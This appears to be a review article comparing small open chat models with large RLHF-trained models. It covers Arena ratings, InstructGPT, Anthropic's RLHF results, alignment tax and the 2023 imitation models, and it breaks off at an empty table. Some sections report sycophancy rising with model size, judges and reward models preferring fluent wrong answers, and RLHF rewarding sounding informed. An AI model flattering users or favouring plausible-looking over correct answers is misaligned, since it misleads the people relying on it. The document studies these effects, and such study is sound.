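# Small open chat models and large RLHF-trained models: how far parameter count matters for perceived helpfulness

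## What is being compared, and how perceived helpfulness is measured

A chat model is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training gradually adjusts numbers in this calculation, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. A larger model has more room to store what its training text contained, but requires more computation for each answer. Since 2022, however, researchers have repeatedly reported that people or automatic judges like the answers of some small chat model as much as those of a model ten or a hundred times its size. How much these reports show about the effect of size depends on which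 models the researchers compared and who judged the answers.

Every chat model starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and a plausible continuation of a question may not answer it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When they asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, it returned three variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which the same group made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations, explained the effect on loans, prices and jobs.

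Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers to example questions more probable. SFT uses the same method as base training, but on far less text, chosen more carefully.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between answers to the same question. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities the model gave them before DPO training.

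In distillation, developers train a smaller student model on example answers, judgements between answers or token probabilities from a stronger teacher model. Because distillation concerns only the source of the training material, it can be combined with the other methods. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, distilled through SFT and then through DPO.

All of these methods can change how good answers seem more than they change how often answers are right. Perceived helpfulness is how good an answer seems to the person or language model comparing it, whether or not it is correct. Tested capability is performance on tasks whose answers someone can check, such as factual questions, mathematics or code. Suppose a user asks how much salt to dissolve in 250 ml of water for a 0.9% solution. The model replies warmly, sets out the sum in numbered steps, adds a tip about boiling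 the water first, and arrives at 22.5 grams instead of the correct 2.25. A reader who does not redo the sum may well prefer this answer to a bare "about 2 g", even though an examiner would mark it wrong.

### Three meanings of "small beats large"

A small aligned model can beat a large model most easily when the large one is a base model. In this literature, "aligned" mostly means trained to do what users want, and that training gives a model a large advantage. In the best-known example, raters preferred the 1.3B version of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) to GPT-3, a 175B base model. Figures from Zheng and colleagues show how large the advantage is. They tested several relatives of LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

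| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, small selection | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Vicuna-7B, trained on its full dataset, and the base model LLaMA-13B have MMLU scores within a tenth of a point of each other, but the smaller Vicuna-7B scores more than three points higher on MT-Bench. Training on only about 3,000 conversations, the "small selection", raised the 7B model's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 and changed its MMLU score by two points. These results show that post-training matters a great deal for perceived helpfulness. They provide very little evidence about the effect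 of size, because the larger model did not receive the same training.

A harder comparison for a small model is with a large model that has had its own alignment training, but earlier and with a different recipe. For example, Tunstall and colleagues claimed in 2023 that Zephyr-7B surpasses Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. Models paired this way differ in almost everything besides parameter count, including the base model, the amount and quality of its training text, the post-training data, and often the post-training method. A win for the small model is real progress, since developers can now get from 7 billion parameters what used to take 70 billion, but it doesn't show how well a 70B model would do with the newer recipe.

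To isolate the effect of size, one has to compare a small and a large model of the same date and recipe. The table contains two such pairs. Vicuna-13B scores 0.39 higher than Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench and five points higher on MMLU. The two Alpacas are level on MT-Bench, but the larger one is eight points ahead on MMLU. This evidence is weak, because the models in each pair differ in size by less than a factor of two, each model has only 160 graded answers, and there are no error margins. Still, it shows that a judge can miss a difference that appears on a knowledge test. If the developers distilled the small model from its large sibling, the small one had a teacher that the large one lacked, so even a same-recipe pair may not have quite the same recipe.

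An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its size. The public leaderboard of Arena (2026) includes Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which is small and proprietary. Nemotron's full name ends in "550B-A55B" because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 55 billion of its parameters, called active parameters, to compute any given token. Parameter counts for proprietary models are often unavailable. Tunstall and colleagues could put only a dash in the size column for GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4, so when a model beats one of them, the difference in size is unknown.

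### Raters, language models and the public

The oldest way to measure preference is to pay people to compare answers under written instructions. The organisers can select the raters, train them and tell them to check facts, but the results may reflect the taste of a fairly small number of people. For example, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143 people behind a well-known Anthropic collection of 338,704 conversations.

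Hiring people is also slow, and from 2023 on many researchers had a strong language model judge answers instead. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades all 160 answers, and the model's score is the mean grade. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn questions and measures a win rate. In the original version, which Tunstall and colleagues used, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. That model was weak enough that the better models' win rates were bunched close to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo won 89% of its comparisons and GPT-4 won 95%, but these win rates don't measure how often GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5-turbo.

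To test how well such a judge stands in for people, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement approached 100% only when one model was much better. It was around 70%, against 50% by chance, for pairs of models with similar win rates, which are the kind of pairs involved when a small model is said to match a large one.

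The same experiments found specific weaknesses in the models used as judges. The researchers padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of the 20 trials, even though it could solve elementary problems of this kind when given them on their own. When GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and was then shown that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Later judges are stronger, but GPT-4 graded the best-known cases of 2023.

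The third source of preferences is the public. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere opened a website named Chatbot Arena, which later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

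Blind voting removes the effect of a model's reputation, and the crowd is far larger than any panel of raters. Chiang and colleagues had votes from 90,051 users by January 2024. But nobody asks these voters to check anything. Conversations then averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on one question and a first impression of two answers. The mix has since shifted somewhat towards longer and harder prompts, because in May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

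### Reading an Arena rating

Arena condenses the votes into one number per model. At first the site used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which updates a player's number after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve. A fixed model does not improve, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains the change to the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all votes alike whatever their order. Software searches for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. The ratings then predict results by this formula, where R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B:

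P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. With equal ratings, each model has a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

On 22 November 2026, the top model on Arena's text leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527, and Granite 4.1 8B, an open-weight model from IBM, scored 1,305. For this 222-point difference, the formula predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon, presumably much the larger model, would win about 78% of votes, with ties split evenly (1/(1 + 10^(−222/400)) ≈ 0.78). This figure doesn't measure the effect of size, because the models also have different makers and training recipes, and Granite had been on the leaderboard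 since May.

Voters tend to reward long and heavily formatted answers, and the rating fit can correct for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term for the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length, and similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. A model's rating then reflects what style does not explain. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, so presentation had considerably raised the rankings of these two smaller versions of larger models. The correction may remove too much, since some answers are longer because they are more complete, and LMSYS concedes that its analysis is only observational. Arena's current ratings include a similar correction.

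The formula has a known bias for pairs of models built with the same recipe. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between different sizes of one model generation are 1.26 times as decisive as the ratings imply. The paper suggests that because these models agree on most things, voters decide on the few details where they differ. Inferring the effect of size from the ratings of two such models therefore tends to understate it.

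A rank carries much less information than a rating because it only counts how many models are rated higher. Granite 4.1 8B ranked 294th of 427, 222 points behind the top model. That averages about three quarters of a point per place, and a one-point lead predicts a win rate of only 50.1%. Each rating also has a margin of error. In a slightly earlier copy of Arena's table, Granite had 1,304 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,134 votes. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks, called a rank spread, beside each rank. The best possible rank counts a model as behind only those whose entire interval lies above its own, while the worst also counts those whose intervals overlap with it. Granite's spread ran from 267th to 302nd. The uncertainty matters far less when Granite is compared with the top model, whose margin was also 10 points. Even if both ratings were off by the full margin in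 opposite directions, the top model's predicted win rate would stay between 76% and 80%.

A model's rank can also change when the model does not. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented its first table after a week of voting. FastChat-T5, a fine-tuned 3B assistant, ranked sixth of nine models, and the base model LLaMA-13B ranked eighth. By November 2026 they ranked 424th and 426th. The first table is weak evidence that voters preferred the smaller model. FastChat-T5 led by 19 points, which predicts that it would win 53 of every 100 votes against LLaMA-13B. The table also gave no confidence intervals and drew on only 4,700 votes across all nine models, and FastChat-T5 had joined towards the end of the week.

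## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants: the same RLHF at several model sizes

OpenAI's 1.3B InstructGPT is best known for beating GPT-3, a much larger model without post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also describes 6B and 175B versions of InstructGPT, and soon afterwards researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, applied one RLHF recipe to models of seven sizes. Comparisons between models trained with the same recipe are better evidence about parameter count than the win over GPT-3.

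### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers to write and compare answers, screening them partly on how well they recognised harmful output. According to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), most prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The labelers wrote the rest, mainly to get the project started, because customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

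In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. After one pass through the data, the models were getting worse at predicting example answers they had not seen. But the researchers made 16 passes because people liked the answers better after longer training.

For the second step, the reward model, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons: a ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

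loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r_w is the reward for the answer the labeler preferred, and r_l is the reward for the other one. The function σ turns the difference r_w − r_l into a predicted probability that a labeler would choose the first answer.

Suppose a customer asks for a two-paragraph summary, and the labeler prefers answer A, which has two paragraphs, to answer B, which has five. Early in training, the reward model gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35, and the loss is −log 0.35 ≈ 1.04. Training then raises A's reward and lowers B's. If they reach 1.1 and 0.3, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The strength of the correction is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.65 to 0.31, so the pairs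 the reward model ranks wrongly change it most.

Because only differences between rewards affect the loss, the researchers shifted the whole scale so that the labelers' own example answers had an average reward of zero. Arena ratings use the same formula in different units, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 rating points.

OpenAI used a 6B reward model for every size of InstructGPT, partly because training a 175B one could be unstable. The reward model was therefore more than four times the size of the 1.3B chat model but much smaller than the 175B one.

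The third step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, while limiting how far each update could move it. The full objective is:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π_RL(z) ]

In the first part, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is its reward. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the model from the first step. The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was after SFT, the logarithm is about 3. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, the answer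 loses 0.3 points of reward. This discourages the chat model from drifting towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model's training data included no similar answers that labelers had rejected.

The second part of the objective rewards the model for still predicting z, ordinary text of the kind used in base training. RLHF without this part lowered scores on several public tests. Adding it reversed most of the drop, and labelers liked the answers about as much. OpenAI calls this variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it in the paper.

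Training the 175B InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

### What the InstructGPT result compared

Labelers judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose prompts had not appeared in the training data. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 received an introductory text with examples that helped it behave like an assistant. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find such a text, and the reward model's scores determined which text was used. On the Arena rating scale, 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 points and 71% to about 155, so the text closed roughly half the gap without any change to GPT-3's parameters.

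The 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had this help. The result is less surprising given what customers wanted. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 replied with more writing assignments, while the 175B InstructGPT wrote the story.

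Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the larger model, GPT-3, was untuned, so a developer who intends to use RLHF anyway can't infer from this result whether a larger model would be worth having.

The chart at the start of the InstructGPT paper shows how often labelers preferred each model to the 175B model trained only with SFT. The win rate of the RLHF-trained models rises with size from 1.3B to 6B to 175B. OpenAI therefore did not find that a 1.3B model was as helpful as a 175B model with the same training. The popular version of the result compares a small model with a large model that was trained differently.

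The labelers' judgements were reasonably consistent, though far from unanimous. Labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Labelers who had produced none agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group, so it is unlikely that the models had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained them. However, all the labelers were judging responses to requests that someone else had written, and had to guess what the customer wanted.

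It is harder to establish whether the preferred answers from the 1.3B InstructGPT were also more correct. On tasks that require the model to use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. But these figures are averages over three model sizes, so they do not give the rate for the 1.3B model. RLHF also generally brought a small improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The only exception was the 1.3B InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

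*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) separates size from RLHF more clearly with a narrower test. GPT-3 and InstructGPT models had to remove offensive words from a sentence, a task whose result can be checked. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard error.

| Model | About 350M | About 1.3B | About 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.8 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
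| InstructGPT | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 0.6 | 35.6 ± 1.3 |

On this task, the 175B GPT-3 was right 15 times as often as the 1.3B InstructGPT, even though labelers preferred the 1.3B model on customers' prompts. RLHF changed accuracy by less than four points at every size, whereas going from 1.3B to 175B raised it by more than 30. One word-editing task does not represent everything customers ask for, and the smaller sizes are approximate. Still, RLHF had clearly not given the 1.3B model the abilities of the 175B model.

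### How preference changed with size at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers began measuring the effect of size a year earlier, before they used RLHF. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes seven base models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before and all trained on the same mix of text. The researchers turned them into assistants using only a 4,600-word prompt, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Contractors then chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. They made about 6,000 comparisons across five of the model sizes.

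From 197 million to 13 billion parameters, each fourfold increase in size added about the same number of points to a model's rating. Between 13B and 52B, the rating barely moved. The researchers did not believe that these two models were equally capable. They attributed the result to the judging, because the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. They did not test this explanation, and another possibility is that ordinary requests left the 52B model little room to do visibly better. In either case, the contractors' choices stopped reflecting model size while the models were still very weak by today's standards.

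In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied RLHF across the same range of sizes. They started with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would with a long prompt when the prompt is absent, and used no example answers written by labelers. Crowdworkers then held conversations with Anthropic's models, choosing between two answers at each turn. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of the two. The researchers trained reward models, which they call preference models, on these choices and used PPO with a very small KL penalty.

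Crowdworkers rated larger models higher, among both the context-distilled models and the RLHF models. RLHF raised the ratings of small and large models by about the same amount, so it did not help the small ones catch up.

This fits with OpenAI's headline, because a small tuned model can match a huge untuned one even if size still helps just as much after tuning. Suppose, hypothetically, that quadrupling a model's size adds 50 rating points and that RLHF adds 150 points at any size. A small model with RLHF then ties with an untuned model 64 times as large, since three quadruplings also add 150 points. If the large model also gets RLHF, it leads by 150 points again, which predicts that it will win 70% of comparisons.

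The experiment is an imperfect test of parameter count because the small models' training relied a good deal on large models. In context distillation, models of every size learned from the token probabilities of a 52B model, and almost all the human comparisons were of answers from 52B models. The comparisons may have put the small models at a disadvantage, since a preference model trained mostly on a 52B model's answers has few examples of the mistakes a tiny model makes. Bai and colleagues also found that smaller models were generally harder to train stably, and thought it notable that models more than fifty times smaller improved at all.

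A separate experiment suggests that small chat models benefit from training against a large preference model. The researchers trained each chat model twice, once against a 52B preference model and once against a preference model of its own size. Training against the smaller preference models eventually gave poor results, at least as scored by the 52B preference model. The quality of a small RLHF-trained model can therefore depend on a much larger model that only its developers need to run.

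The crowdworkers' choices were also a loose guide to correctness. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. They agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. The preference models trained on their choices had the same weakness. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a fluent explanation that wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win. Anthropic's preference models scored the fluent answer much higher. The researchers wrote this item themselves, so it differs from what a model would normally produce, but training a chat model on such scores rewards it for sounding informed.

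### The alignment tax on small models

People preferred the models' responses more after RLHF at every model size, but scores on capability tests did not improve at every size. A drop in these scores caused by alignment training is called an alignment tax, and a gain is called an alignment bonus.

The first sign that the alignment tax depends on model size came from the 2021 assistant prompt. Askell and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on Python code on two sets of programming problems, with and without the prompt's 14 conversations placed before each problem. The smaller models solved clearly fewer problems with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the 13B and 52B models solved more. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores, with no clear relation to model size.

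RLHF produced a similar split between small and large models. Bai and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU. When the models received only the question, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models, with the change coming at roughly 10 billion parameters. RLHF also hurt small models and helped large ones on Python programming, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. On TruthfulQA, RLHF helped the large models, and the benefit grew with size. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that its smallest InstructGPT model was the only one that didn't improve on that test.

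The bonus probably comes more from understanding the request than from new knowledge. When the prompt included several solved examples before each question, the large RLHF models did only about as well as their base models. The gain in programming was modest, and a prompt with a couple of coding examples improved the 52B base model slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF did not improve even the large models on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

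RLHF raised crowdworkers' ratings of the small models' answers but lowered the models' scores on tests with checkable answers. This drop, called an alignment tax, matters for claims that small models can replace large ones. A developer who measured only preference would have seen an improvement.

The size of the alignment tax depends on the training recipe as well as on the model, so the boundary of 10 billion parameters is not fixed. Anthropic's human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, which may have suited the large models better. Its researchers also presented multiple-choice questions in a format that, by their own account, favoured large models and made some improvements with size look too abrupt. Unlike OpenAI, they did not mix pretraining text into RLHF. OpenAI's mixture removed most of the tax and lifted InstructGPT above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible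 continuations, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

### Correcting newer models from 0.5B to 72B

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) measured how much extra training it takes to correct a particular fault in models of different sizes. It used the seven base versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the method and the rules for interpreting the results before the main runs. The training was not RLHF, and no people judged the answers, so the results do not measure perceived helpfulness.

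Each model received a small set of additional trainable parameters, called an adapter, while its original parameters stayed fixed. Training continued until the fault had become rarer than a chosen target at two successive checks. The model's MMLU score also had to stay within two points of where it began, so a model could not pass by losing its other abilities. Canale then fitted the computation needed, B, to a power of the parameter count, N:

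B(N) = a × N^α

The exponent α describes how the total training computation grows with model size. Each training example takes computation in proportion to the model's size, so α = 1 means that every model needs the same number of examples. If α is below 1, larger models need fewer examples, and if it is below 0, they need so few that the total computation falls. The table applies the two main estimates to a model with ten times as many parameters. The ranges in brackets are wide because they allow for several faults being tested at once.

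| Fault | Exponent α | Computation needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.89 times as much | 0.09 times as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 7.8 times as much | 0.78 times as many |

For false answers, Canale used TruthfulQA with two options per question and a target of at most 10% wrong. The total computation hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). Taken alone, this suggests that large models are far easier to make truthful, but much of that advantage reflects their lower starting rate of false answers. Before any corrective training, the rate fell from 53% to 12% as size increased, so the largest model was already almost at the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with a range of 0.10 to 1.00, too wide to establish an advantage for large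 models under the study's rules. A repeat on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B did favour the larger models under both targets.

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts or arguments. In these tests, a fictional user states an opinion and then asks a question related to it. Larger untrained models matched the user's view more often, with rates rising from 61% to 96%. Canale trained the models to answer as they would have without the stated opinion, until the rate was at most 55%. The exponent of 0.89 is officially undetermined because its range includes values at which larger models need fewer examples and values at which they need more. Canale added two 72B runs because the only one in the original plan had been erratic. The estimate moved to 0.83, with a range of 0.52 to 1.15, so the exponent was still undetermined. Even this range may be too narrow, since the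 2,000 test items come from only 55 underlying questions.

Larger models in the same family of untrained models therefore gave answers that were both more truthful and more flattering. A rater who does not check facts might like both changes, so large models may seem more helpful partly because they flatter more.

The smallest models had a problem similar to the alignment tax. Canale ran six corrections on the 0.5B model, three for false answers and three for undesirable stated goals such as seeking power or wealth. Only one met its target without lowering the model's MMLU score by more than two points. The 0.6B Qwen3 model never met either target. These models are far below the 10 billion parameters at which RLHF began to raise benchmark scores instead of lowering them in 2022, but the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because an adapter trained on two-option questions is a much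 lighter intervention than RLHF.

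## Open models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic had built their assistants on large collections of human judgements. In early 2023, university researchers found a cheaper way to turn a base model into an assistant. They used SFT to train LLaMA, which Meta had just made available for research, to reproduce answers from OpenAI's models. They paid for these answers or copied them from conversations that users had posted online. This is a form of distillation, often called model imitation when the student's developers see only the teacher's text and not its token probabilities.

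### Alpaca, Vicuna and the 90% claim

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca, a 7B assistant, at Stanford for less than $600. They began with 175 instructions and answers written by people, showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and asked it for more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Training LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100.

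The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, chance could move Alpaca's share by about seven points either way, and the judges were also the model's own developers. The result also depended heavily on the test. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the same 52,000 examples. On AlpacaEval, their model won only 21% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Alpaca's developers warned that it made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

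Vicuna-13B followed within weeks. LMSYS, the academic group that soon afterwards opened Chatbot Arena, made it by training LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their ChatGPT sessions. The training cost about $300. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS announced that the model had reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but described the evaluation in a note as "fun and non-scientific".

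The developers obtained the figure with 80 questions, which they wrote with GPT-4's help. For each question, they gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer alongside another model's, and GPT-4 scored each out of 10. They then added up the scores, so the highest possible total was 800.

| Other model | Its total | Vicuna's total | Lower total as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 74% |
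| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim comes from the 92% in the last row, but the other rows show how little such percentages mean. Alpaca earned 83% of Vicuna's marks, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Even the base model LLaMA-13B earned 74%. GPT-4 rarely gave very low marks, so a model could lose almost every comparison and still appear to have most of its rival's "quality". GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45%.

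Public votes soon gave similar results, with Vicuna close to ChatGPT in perceived helpfulness and Alpaca well behind. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, had a rating of 1,155, Vicuna-13B had 1,083 and Alpaca-13B had 904. By the rating formula, GPT-3.5-turbo would win about 60% of votes against Vicuna and 81% against Alpaca.

Vicuna-13B came closer to GPT-3.5 in the humanities than in mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues compared models on MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its humanities comparisons against the other models tested, and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%. In mathematics, the win rates were 18.0% and 63.8%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, 18 points more than Vicuna-13B.

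### A blind comparison and a set of tests

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability transfers to models trained to imitate it. They assembled a broad set of ChatGPT's answers: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chat groups. They trained the base models GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and LLaMA (7B and 13B) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data.

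Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Each worker saw an instruction and two unlabelled answers, and could choose either one or call them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so a model that won 30% of comparisons, tied 40% and lost 30% would also score 70%. Still, it suggests near parity with a much more capable system. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, which excluded one of the areas where a weak model's mistakes matter most.

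Broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, or Natural Questions, which asks for short facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, and some scores fell. More imitation data did not improve the scores, and the crowd workers' ratings levelled off quickly as the data grew. Moving to a larger base model raised both the test scores and the ratings.

Imitation did work when the researchers targeted a single test. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, repeatedly showed ChatGPT a random five, and asked for similar ones. ChatGPT produced 6,000 new questions with answers a few words long. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly, which was 31% for ChatGPT.

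| Model | Base model | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation training closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the 7B base model and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the 13B model. Training on a far larger set of general conversations lowered both models' scores.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the training data is relevant to the test. A base model gets its knowledge from roughly a thousand times as much text as the imitation data contains. A small set of examples cannot replace that knowledge across every subject, but it can cover one type of question well. They also suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. This fits the narrow result, since 6,000 invented questions are unlikely to contain many of the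 facts in the test.

The form of the answers probably contributed too. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, so a model trained to reply "Frank Sinatra" can score where one trained to write a friendly paragraph about him cannot, even if both identify the right singer. Some of the gain from narrow imitation, and some of the loss from broad imitation, may therefore reflect the form of the answers rather than a change in knowledge. The researchers attribute the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the tests.

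### How wrong answers got past the raters

The things the imitation models did learn help explain the crowd workers' ratings. Gudibande and colleagues compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on several points of style. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, they also compared two of its answers to each prompt.

| Feature of the answers | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
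|---|---|---|---|---|
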